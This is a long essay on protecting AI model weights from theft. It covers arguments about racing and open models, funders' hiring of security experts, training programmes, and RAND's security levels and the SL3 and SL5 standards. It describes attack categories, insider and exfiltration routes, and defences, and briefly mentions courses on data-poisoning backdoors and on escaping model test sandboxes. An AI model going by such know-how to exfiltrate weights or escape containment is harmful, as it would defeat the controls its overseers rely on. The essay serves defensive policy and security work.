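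The same condition applies to the fear that someone reckless will deploy a model first, because a thief can be first only if the maker has not yet deployed it. The 2019 argument is therefore strongest for a finished, dangerous model that a company is keeping from the public, and much weaker for one already on sale with an open rival model a few months behind.

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value when better models replace them. He replied that this might matter to countries competing for economic advantage, although a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible, and that person would not care that a better one existed. This answers Rodriguez's question well, but it doesn't address the objection that someone who can get an equally dangerous open-weight model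 for free has no need to steal one.

### Races, and secrets that fit in someone's head

The last premise, that fear of theft speeds up races, is harder to test. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival and wants to test its new model for four months before deploying it. If the weights are safe, it can finish testing and still deploy two months before the rival. But if the rival steals the weights on the first day and deploys at once, only the rival will be using the model during those four months. A company that expects this has a strong reason to test less. Security that delayed the theft by four months would remove that reason.

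AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, similarly argues that if others can immediately steal AI that can greatly speed up AI research, its developer can't put much emphasis on safety without losing the race. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner told Americans worried about competition with China that the trillions of dollars they would invest would not matter if China could steal the weights.

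Even perfect security would not give the careful company unlimited time. If open-weight developers are four months behind, they will have an equivalent model by the time the company finishes its tests. This short lag reduces the value of both stealing a model and preventing the theft, unless the open developers slow down too.

Better security might even encourage racing, because winning is worth more if rivals cannot steal the winner's weights. Brundage noted in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that tightens security on its own will also slow down its research and products. Employees who cannot use the weights may find it harder to contribute, and researchers who cannot see one another's work may miss problems. Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the time that security gives a cautious developer. I expect the answer to differ between a company with a long lead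 and one struggling to keep up.

A rival may also catch up without the weights. An engineer can't memorize a terabyte of weights but can remember a better training method and take it to another employer. Nevo listed the code, the training data and specific insights about algorithms among the other things worth protecting, and RAND has since published a separate report on protecting such insights. Brundage also mentioned distillation, which means using a model to create a similar one, typically by training on its answers. Distillation may explain some of the open-weight developers' speed, in which case better protection against it would lengthen the four-month lag.

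Someone who has only the training methods must still pay for a training run. Protecting the weights is therefore most effective against attackers who could not afford one, such as a terrorist group. It is less effective against a state with plenty of computing power, which might rebuild the model from stolen methods, although a state in a hurry would still prefer to steal the weights.

### Who should have the weights?

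Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the one file that held the company's model weights. He said the company's main concern was non-proliferation (keeping powerful technology from people who might misuse it), and that the file's commercial value mattered much less.

Several people VentureBeat quoted disliked this way of thinking about weights. A Stanford policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and others said that open models counter market concentration, encourage innovation and improve transparency. It argued that policymakers should ask how much risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models and older technology, and found the evidence of added risk quite limited. William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, said it was too late to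 worry about leaks because people already knew how to train models and many weights were free. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that openness usually improves security because anyone can look for flaws.

Patry's argument works better for software than for models. As Heather Frase of Georgetown University pointed out, a flaw in an open-source operating system mostly hurts the people who install it. A person who misuses an open model usually hurts someone else, such as the victim of an identity-theft scam, and having more people inspect the weights won't necessarily protect that victim. Falcon's point about existing models is stronger, and Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 did not pose the biggest risks. Nevo was not worried about the models of the time either. He thought it plausible that within two years models would be significant to national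 security, and that companies were not on track to protect those models.

Another objection is that restricting access to model weights concentrates power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published on the site of the AI group fast.ai, criticized a proposal to regulate the most advanced AI. It argued that anyone with a full copy of a powerful model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service. If only a few established companies have full copies, they gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Schneier's *Open-Source LLMs* reported a similar view among developers of open models, who preferred a more democratic research environment to control by a small number of corporations.

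Karnofsky had already doubted that giving everyone access as soon as possible was a good long-term policy, since AI might become more powerful than nuclear weapons. He thought open release could also add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. A former Meta employee made a similar case in Tech Policy Press against what he called the uncontrolled release of powerful, unsecured systems.

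These replies do not remove the worry about power. Karnofsky shared some of it. He feared that someone really bad might gain a great deal of power by leading in AI or by being the least cautious. He argued that people with good values should control more of the powerful systems. But the critics doubt that a few companies and states will have such values, or that anyone could remove them if they didn't. Better security would also protect the weights of owners with bad values.

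Still, theft is a poor way to reduce concentrated power. Open release gives everyone the model at the same time, while theft gives it to one government or criminal group, probably in secret. Someone can therefore favour open models and still want companies to guard their unreleased ones. Meta, which took roughly this position, published Llama 2's weights but promised to restrict access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models. The remaining disagreement, which security engineers can't settle, is over which models a company should be allowed to withhold.

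### Why the argument suited these funders

Funders of catastrophic-risk work already believed that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the biggest single issue, and theft could undo a careful developer's work to prevent it. Funders more worried about biological weapons had reason to pay for the same security measures, because a thief could use a stolen model to help make such weapons. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that security was valuable whichever AI risk a person cared about most, which made it attractive to people who disagreed about the risks.

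Security was also work that an established profession knew how to do. Karnofsky called it a relatively mature field, in which people could learn elsewhere and apply their skills to AI. Some of the work would be new research, but much of it meant getting companies to take precautions that specialists already recommended. Funders could pay for this without first deciding who had the deeper security mindset, and they could test the results by having someone try to break in. The work could also be useful without preventing theft entirely, since delaying a theft by six months would give the company that much more time.

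Some of Karnofsky's readers wondered why AI companies couldn't hire security professionals with no special concern about catastrophe. Zabel and Muehlhauser had partly answered this in 2019. They thought people worried about global catastrophes might focus more on defending against states, while a company protecting its revenue might be satisfied with keeping out criminals and competitors.

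## The search for security experts, from 2018 to now

Open Philanthropy started a preliminary search for a full-time information security expert in February 2018, before it began urging people worried about catastrophe to learn security. The post was still empty when Zabel and Muehlhauser described the search in 2019.

The expert would have judged which security measures were feasible and how much each might deter an attacker, helped grantees adopt them, and drawn more security specialists into work on catastrophic risks. The grantees included biosecurity researchers as well as AI organizations. A researcher who studies countermeasures against different pathogens may find and record a weakness in a country's defences so that someone can fix it. A state with a secret bioweapons programme would also find that record useful, and may have hackers who can steal it.

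### Why the search failed

Senior security professionals repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that security hiring was a seller's market. A talented candidate could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures, often with a large team to run and interesting problems to solve. Helping a funder's grantees was less prestigious than working at a big technology company and would do less for the candidate's later career. The work also didn't match a familiar title such as security analyst or chief information security officer, which put off cautious applicants.

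A higher salary might have made up for some of this, but it isn't clear how much Open Philanthropy was willing to pay. When it advertised a different security post in 2023, it offered about $114,000 to $146,000, near the bottom of the range it said good candidates could earn.

Open Philanthropy's staff also knew too little about security to judge candidates with confidence, an obstacle that had little to do with pay. Amber, the investor in Yudkowsky's dialogues, has much the same problem. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people who shared their concerns would enter the profession and become trusted advisers who could assess others. Such advisers might help with later hires, but someone would still have to assess the first one without their help.

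Whoever got the job would also learn where the grantees were vulnerable, so one careless or dishonest hire could expose several organizations at once. Grantees might feel obliged to cooperate with an expert recommended by a funder, even if they had misgivings. A small charity may not want to tell its main funder that the expert is no good, whereas a company can dismiss a poor security chief.

One reader of the 2019 post had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. Open Philanthropy had also tried a few consultants, but they hadn't met its needs. It wanted someone closer to a security officer, who could work out how a foreign state might attack an unusual organization, design partly custom defenses, find out how much inconvenience the staff would tolerate, and perhaps train them.

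This was a lot to ask of one person, especially one who also had to build a new field. The search probably failed partly because of how Open Philanthropy had designed the post. It later paid outside organizations such as RAND to work on AI security. Those organizations could assess their own candidates, and other grantees could ignore the organizations' advice without offending a funder.

### The vacancies of 2023 and 2026

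In late 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) announced a large hiring round because its catastrophic-risk teams were understaffed and had turned down some potentially promising opportunities. Two of the jobs involved security.

One advertisement was for a grantmaker in technical AI governance. It divided the subject into six parts and listed information security last. One of the three ideal candidates it described had protected sensitive data and systems at a major technology company. The advertisement referred readers to Zabel and Muehlhauser's post for an account of the security work.

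The other post, Security Associate or Lead, involved looking after the biosecurity team's own systems, which had "significant information and operational security bottlenecks". Open Philanthropy, which had started looking for a security expert more than five years earlier, preferred applicants with experience in information security but would consider a quick learner with a "security mindset". It wanted the same mindset in the person who would set up the team's Washington office and buy its supplies.

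In 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, finally advertised a job titled AI information security specialist, as part of a round in which it hoped to hire at least ten people. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* says the specialist's grants would cover protecting weights and training methods, preventing sabotage, securing hardware and software supply chains, and giving outside auditors safe access to models. The specialist would join the team Muehlhauser leads.

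This is a much clearer sign of security's standing than one-sixth of a job. But the specialist would make grants, whereas the expert sought in 2018 was supposed to secure grantees' computers. Under the round's general requirements, applicants did not need technical expertise, so Coefficient Giving may have hired a grantmaker who still relies on others to judge the engineering. In the advertisement, the organization described its biggest constraint as people, not funding.

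### How many experts did the field need?

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on global catastrophic risks had room for about 3 to 15 people with substantial security expertise, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 people within ten years. They called demand above 75 at least "plausible" if AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

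The ten years end in 2029, so only an interim check is possible. One way to do it is to count the people and vacancies that can be named from 2025 and 2026:

- Three people work at Security Level 5, a company that is designing data centres to withstand the most capable states, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs people entering AI safety with mentors.
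- One person is the technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team (MATS's *Keri Warr*).
- Two run Heron, an organization that recruits security professionals into AI work, and one founded the AI Security Forum, which holds events on the subject. All three appear on the AI Security Forum's list of people at its 2025 event in Tel Aviv.
- Two are vacancies: the specialist post at Coefficient Giving and one at OpenAI for someone to lead the security of its data centres.

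That makes nine, which would have fit within the 2019 estimate. But nine is a minimum, because it leaves out the rest of the Anthropic team, the people OpenAI's new security leader would recruit, and everyone at RAND and Irregular.

Security Level 5 says that its work brought together more than 100 security engineering specialists from AI companies, the US intelligence community and elsewhere. That is more than 75, but it counts people who contributed to a project, and some of them presumably have intelligence jobs that would exist even if nobody worried about catastrophic AI.

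The result depends mostly on whether an ordinary security job at an AI company counts. It probably should, because Zabel and Muehlhauser tied their highest figure to the growth of AI projects, which would matter much less if they had only nonprofits in mind. If these jobs count, demand has almost certainly passed 25 and may well have passed 75, though only the companies' headcounts could confirm this. If the forecast covers only people hired for their concern about catastrophe, the number could be far smaller.

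### 80,000 Hours recommends the career

Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours, whose staff were considering research into security careers in 2019. In April 2023 the organization added information security to its top-ranked paths.

80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* relied partly on the argument about stolen AI models and on a similar one about instructions for making a dangerous virus. It also said that people at important organizations, particularly AI companies, often described security roles as very important but hard to fill. Many of these employers wanted staff who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. The career also seemed fairly safe for the individual, because someone who never found a job in AI safety would still have skills that other employers wanted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected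 employment of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

The employment forecast is a good reason not to fear a career in security, but it doesn't measure how many specialists AI safety needs. It even suggests that the shortage would continue, since growing demand elsewhere gives specialists more reasons to turn down a small nonprofit. The evidence from AI companies is more relevant, but it comes from conversations and includes no count of unfilled posts.

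Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the career review behind the ranking, warned that some employers want security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and that specialists there often find they make little difference. Small organizations may have room for only one specialist, who needs to know about everything from laptops to cloud accounts and has nobody to learn from. Bloomfield therefore advised beginners to spend their first few years somewhere with good security practices, such as a technology company or a bank. A beginner who started in 2023 and followed this advice would not have been much help to an AI safety organization until about 2026.

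### Training the missing experts

In 2019 there was no course for the kind of specialist Open Philanthropy wanted. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the best option was to train on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at a government agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They expected the training to be hard and did not know how many would finish it. One reader soon reported that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, and that they had been accepted.

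Funders then began to pay for training directly. Open Philanthropy funded a pilot programme in Israel, run by the local effective altruism group, but publicly described its purpose only as "information security talent development". Israel has since become one of the field's centres, with Heron offering shared workspace in Tel Aviv. It is unknown whether the pilot contributed to Israel's growing role.

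In December 2024, the funder turned to students. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a grant for a bootcamp of several weeks to teach cybersecurity to students interested in AI safety. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* shows what such a course can involve, though the two may be unconnected. Each day covers a weakness and a defence against it, and most days also cover a real incident. On the day about stolen credentials, for example, students discuss the 2011 breach of the security company RSA, then spend the rest of the day in pairs building a system in which a login works only on the device it was issued for. Other days cover tampering with software before it reaches the user, and confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a computer is processing it. Applicants don't need a background in security.

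The AI Security Bootcamp (AISB), held in London in August 2025, was also for beginners in security, though they had to know some machine learning. According to AISB's *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, participants would study cryptography and networks, then the hardware that AI runs on, and then attacks such as planting hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. In the last week they would build a defence, reproduce a famous cyberattack in a controlled setting, or try, with permission, to break into a system. The organizers hoped everyone would leave with "a well-practiced security mindset", which Schneier had thought much harder to teach than cryptography.

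AISB's second course, held in Singapore in April 2026, instead taught security professionals with at least five years' experience about AI. It covered stealing model weights, escaping from the sealed environments in which companies test models, and guarding data centres, and spent part of one day on RAND's report. The course ended two days before DEF CON Singapore, a hacker conference, so professionals coming for the conference could attend both in one trip.

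Heron's fellowship also recruits experienced professionals. They work in small research teams, and AI security researchers advise them as they produce a paper, a technical report or a working prototype. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, fellows can keep their jobs because the minimum commitment is eight hours a week, and they receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. Apart Research, a group that organizes AI safety research, is a partner in the programme.

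MATS has more than one security stream. Fellows who join the Security Level 5 team may test the physical defences of a prototype data centre, find trustworthy suppliers for its parts, or measure how much less researchers get done on machines with no outside connection. The team is looking for future founders and project leaders and discourages anyone who needs close supervision from applying. The Anthropic engineer's stream covers similar subjects, including AI tools for spotting employees who might be stealing secrets. It requires some experience in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and fellows must prefer work that will be useful within a year to work that looks impressive. In a third stream, *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, possible projects include securing model weights and creating more routes for people to enter AI safety.

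| Programme | Who it is for | Length | Planned places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge and Boston bootcamp, funded December 2024 | Students interested in AI safety | Several weeks | – |
| AISB, London, August 2025 | AI researchers and engineers new to security | 4 weeks | 20 |
| Heron fellowship, applications due December 2025 | Experienced security professionals | 4 months, part-time | – |
| AISB, Singapore, April 2026 | Security professionals with at least 5 years' experience | 7 days | 10–12 |
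| MATS, Security Level 5 stream | Engineers with at least 3 years in security, infrastructure or related work | – | – |

The London figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, which records an Open Philanthropy grant for a four-week AI security bootcamp. The grant went to the company where AISB's founder works, so the bootcamp is very probably the same course.

There is little public evidence about what became of the participants. The course announcements describe only plans, and a grant to train twenty people doesn't show how many of them found security jobs. The best-documented career is that of Thiergart, who was a MATS fellow in 2023 and now runs Security Level 5. But her project at MATS was about steering a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity, and she later led research at MIRI, so her career is better evidence for the value of general AI safety training than for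 that of security courses.

### Too many specialists?

By the time these courses appeared, some people thought the recruitment drive had gone too far. One adviser had mentored people in effective altruism on cybersecurity and IT careers for several years, and had often told them to stay in those fields instead of retraining as machine learning researchers. After the community took up information security, people in other areas of technology began asking him how to become security specialists, and he thought many of them should stay where they were.

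He reasoned that security depends on the whole system. Engineers who run servers and networks well make them easier to protect, even if "security" is not in their job title. He thought an organization with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technologists. AI safety organizations also needed people to build and maintain the cloud systems they test models on.

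In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, a reader raised another doubt about numbers, asking why organizations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain what was different about their needs. The reply was that some had tried. One company with altruistic aims told its contractors that it wanted to protect its mission, but the contractors wrote policies warning staff not to cost the company a sale. The security chief of a large technology company suggested that AI companies buy insurance against cyberattacks. Insurance would compensate the company but would do nothing for the people whom a foreign government might manipulate with a stolen model.

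The reader found these examples helpful but argued that if contractors had the skills and lacked only an understanding of the mission, a small consultancy could show organizations how to brief and manage them. The field would need a few people who understood both security and the mission, rather than many new specialists. This argument is good for routine work, such as installing a security product, but weaker for Open Philanthropy's original problem, because a consultancy with access to many organizations' weaknesses would also need someone to vet it.

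The two AISB courses planned only about 30 places between them, so the training programmes can hardly have created an oversupply of specialists. Career advice reaches far more people. 80,000 Hours now claims more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. If one in 5,000 changed careers because of the ranking, there would be 100 new specialists, more than the highest number that Zabel and Muehlhauser called plausible. Nobody seems to have counted how many did. The adviser's evidence also covers only the people who came to him for help, mostly at conferences.

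The newer programmes suggest that he was right about which skills were scarce. AISB switched from beginners to people with five years' experience in less than a year, and the Security Level 5 team accepts infrastructure engineers on the same terms as security engineers. The organizers evidently saw more value in experienced people, though this doesn't prove that there were too many beginners.

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, published *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. In it, the head of its AI governance team gave two examples of missing security projects. One was software that would let a company develop and run its models almost entirely within confidential computing. The other was software for network routers that would help companies detect and block attempts to copy weights out of the building. Both need people who can build infrastructure,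 so a recent bootcamp graduate is unlikely to take on either as a first project.

The gaps remained mainly because funders weren't receiving promising applications. Coefficient Giving decided to plan the missing projects itself, look for suitable founders and persuade them to accept funding. This required more staff time than waiting for proposals, so it advertised for recruiters to find the founders and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful applicant.

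## RAND's security levels and the standards built on them

To identify missing security projects, a funder needs some idea of what a complete defence would contain. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser could argue that AI companies needed protection from states, but they had no list of what a company would have to buy, build or forbid. RAND provided one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published as an interim report in 2023 and in final form in May 2024. The report describes how someone might steal a model's weights, which attackers could do it, and what would stop them.

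Several people who had argued for better security took part in RAND's study. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, co-wrote the interim report. In the final report, RAND thanks Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, and names Christiano and Anthropic's Jason Clinton among its experts. The study is therefore not independent evidence that stolen weights could cause a catastrophe. It wasn't meant to be, since it leaves open how dangerous any particular model is and how much protection it needs.

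### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people (the study's conclusion says 31). Six were national security officials who specialize in information security, and six were prominent security experts from industry. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two were specialists in insider threats, meaning people who misuse the access their jobs give them. More than half of the 32 worked or had worked at an AI company. They knew the systems better than outsiders could, but many of them would also be affected by the study's recommendations.

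The researchers compiled a list of attacks from these interviews and a review of academic papers, government documents and security reports. Most were included because someone had already carried them out. RAND also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. Readers can't check the secret ones, but leaving them out would have understated the threat from the attackers who hide best.

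The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate one another in person. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

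A low score is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If an attack works one time in ten, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The researchers used the scores to help sort defences into levels. A defence against a particular attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack, which RAND takes to mean a score above 1. Eight attacks scored 1 for criminals and other weaker attackers but higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can skip the defences against those attacks. The researchers adjusted the results over several rounds of consultation, and they don't claim that a formula could derive the levels from the scores.

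### Thirty-eight attacks

The study sorts its 38 attacks into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 attacks in total, cover common computer security problems: running unauthorized code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The backup that the testers found on an unencrypted drive at the chemical company is an example of bypassing access controls. Another category covers five attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model until the attacker can imitate it. The other four categories contain 18 attacks and cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and people an attacker can bribe, threaten or place in a job.

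A company can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Even if its software is flawless, a thief may still bribe an engineer. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and says that many security experts don't realize how accessible some attacks have become.

High prices can also mislead a company into thinking that nobody would spend that much to attack it. A state that buys an unknown flaw in a web browser for $500,000 can use it repeatedly. If it does so in fifty operations, the flaw costs only $10,000 per operation.

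The five classes of attacker are classes of operation, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. The fourth class covers the standard operations of the leading states, which can run more than 100 a year. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, with teams that study a single target and build tools for it. A company deciding how much protection it needs therefore has to consider both whether a state wants its weights and how badly.

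### The five levels

Each security level describes the protection a company needs against the matching class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it. The defences here are a small selection.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; records of who opened sensitive files; basic staff training |
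| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews; rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Use of the weights only through restricted software; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of employees |
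| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; very few trusted suppliers |

SL2 consists mostly of good standard practice, applied everywhere. It also includes strict rules for remote work and a security mindset, which RAND wants managers to promote. SL2 does not address insider threats, although insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

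From SL3 up, RAND assumes that an attacker may get through any single barrier, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance against each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in a hundred and four would let through one in ten thousand. But this calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and an administrator who has the keys to all four can get through them all.

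Cost rises steeply with each level. RAND says many organizations already have much of what SL1 and SL2 require. SL4 requires serious sacrifices of convenience and perhaps different data centres. SL5 was impossible when the study appeared, and reaching it will probably require help from government security agencies. RAND advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but says a company in a hurry should start early on anything that takes years.

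RAND chose a fixed list of defences, which was slightly old-fashioned. General security frameworks had moved towards letting each organization define its own requirements. That suits a firm that will bear its own losses, but it is a problem when the public may bear them, because two companies can both claim to be secure against state attackers and mean quite different things. However, a company that works through a fixed list may neglect a danger specific to it. RAND described its levels as a source of information, not a complete standard or a test that companies could pass.

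### One defence, level by level

A single defence, such as restricting how people read the weights, changes as attackers become more capable. Anyone who can open the file can copy it, including an attacker who has taken over an employee's account.

At SL1, the company limits who may open the file and records each time someone does. At SL2, it removes copies from personal devices, tracks the rest, and gathers them on a few closely controlled systems. RAND considers this step necessary for most of the later measures, because guarding one copy is pointless if the company has forgotten another.

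SL3 adds insiders to the threat model, and the company no longer gives authorized people direct access to the model's weights. They work through a small program that offers a few simple operations and contains as little outside code as possible. Researchers can use this program to run the model, but it has no command for copying the weights. Sensitive actions need a second person's approval, and the company also reduces the number of people with access.

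A state may know of a flaw in that small program, so at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and the company moves the interface onto specialized devices. Hardware also caps how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to get out, though roughly 20,000 words of plain text could still leave each second.

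At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except when the company is serving customers. The rules on moving data should stop even an approved person from leaving the room with much of it. RAND recommends developing a new device for serving customers at this level, based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key on its owner's behalf without revealing it. The new device would use a model's weights without revealing them.

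RAND's experts disagreed strongly about the cap on data. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it would severely hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves. Both views may be right for different companies. If a model writes a million words a second for paying customers, the company needs a cap of about 50 megabits per second, and a thief using all of that could take a terabyte in two days. The cap can be much lower for a model that only a few hundred employees use.

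The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The restricted interface eases this conflict because employees can do their work without being able to copy the weights.

### How firm are the levels?

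The feasibility scores are less exact than they look. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. If nobody objected to a score, the experts may have agreed with it or not considered it closely.

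The researchers also threw out opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not carry out an attack when they had done so several times. This is sensible, but it mostly removes opinions that underestimate attackers, because past cases can hardly ever show that an attack is impossible. The scores may therefore overstate what attackers can do. RAND would answer that the public record understates it, because many of its national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

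A more basic limit is that the scores describe attacks on a company with SL1 defences, so they indicate what a state could do to an ordinary technology firm. They don't measure whether the SL4 defences would stop that state, and that assessment rests on the experts' judgement.

That judgement was least settled for SL4 and SL5, where the risk of catastrophe is greatest. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about the details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore less reliable for the precautions that a charitable funder might have to pay for than for those that companies already have commercial reasons to buy.

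The pessimists have a good deal of evidence. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. In 2024, RAND doubted that anyone could use standard products and methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Its definitions reflect this doubt, since a system at each of the first four levels "can likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

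Even if the pessimists are right that a state can't be kept out for good, SL4 may still be worthwhile for the delay it causes, provided Karnofsky was right that a few months matter. RAND's scale doesn't capture this benefit because it doesn't measure how long a defence holds.

The study also covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out protecting the training data, architecture and source code, and preventing someone from secretly altering or disabling a model. RAND mostly assumes the thief is foreign, and warns that companies will find protection much harder in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations.

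### Protecting know-how

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) filled one of these gaps. It covers the know-how behind better models, such as a cheaper way to train one. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

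The report keeps RAND's five classes of attacker and adds five "insight security levels". The 44 attacks it lists follow a different pattern from attacks on weights. It found that human weaknesses, such as a researcher saying too much at a conference, were highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, including amateurs. Limits on data transfer don't prevent such leaks, because a secret can be short enough to share in conversation.

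Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing up people, documents and systems so that few employees know the whole method. The lower levels cost little and resemble normal good practice. At the top two levels, a company might need shielded rooms, government-style background checks, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than equivalent protection for weights would, because know-how is present wherever people work.

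A company can choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. If it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights, it might aim to protect them at the fourth level and its know-how at only the second. It can't neglect the weights altogether, though, because someone who has them may be able to work out some of the methods that produced them.

### Who would make companies comply?

RAND's levels are not binding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, funded partly by Open Philanthropy, examines seven American compliance regimes in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security profession. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that the market alone would not produce enough security, which is also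 the usual argument for charitable spending on AI companies' defences.

A regime worked less well if any of four parts was weak: the organization in charge, the security requirements, the checks on whether firms met them, or the penalties. Mitch and colleagues then sketched four arrangements for AI:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. Government staff would inspect them, try to break in, and suspend operations if necessary.
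- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that met their security conditions.
- An industry body could certify companies that volunteered for outside audits.
- Companies could regulate themselves, while the government shared intelligence and helped with testing and background checks.

The report rates legal standards highest for security and compliance but worst for the burden on industry. Federal purchasing rules rate in the middle on all three. Certification and self-regulation get the same favourable rating on burden, but certification rates higher on security and compliance, so these ratings give little reason to prefer self-regulation. The text is more favourable to self-regulation than the ratings are, describing it as imposing no burden at all. The report doesn't recommend one option over the others. It says strict government rules may be justified if advanced AI could cause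 a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements make sense if it probably won't.

### Standards for SL3 and SL5

RAND's 2024 security levels were worded too loosely for an auditor to do much with them. The next step was to rewrite them in terms of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security Magazine described a draft of the current edition as a collection of hundreds of specific security measures, which the catalogue calls controls. Many security teams already know the numbering, so they can use a standard based on it to see what to change without learning a new system.

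RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 of these controls to protect weights from organized criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 highly feasible attacks, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually within six to twelve months.

SL5 is further off. The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology started the SL5 Task Force as one of its projects in March 2025. The Task Force's leaders include Thiergart, who also runs the company Security Level 5. It published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) thanks contributors including security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, a former cybersecurity director of America's National Security Agency (NSA), and Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' career review. This doesn't mean that they endorse the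 draft, let alone that their employers will follow it.

The draft SL5 standard contains 43 controls in ten families, about a sixth of the number in the SL3 standard, even though SL5 is far more demanding. The count is low because the Task Force wrote up only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and expects companies to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well.

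The draft is an overlay, so it keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds instructions. One control requires an organization to prevent information from leaking out and to test this at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the "Weight Enclave", a sealed part of the network where the protected models run. The limit should hold even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it, and they have not yet set a figure for the limit.

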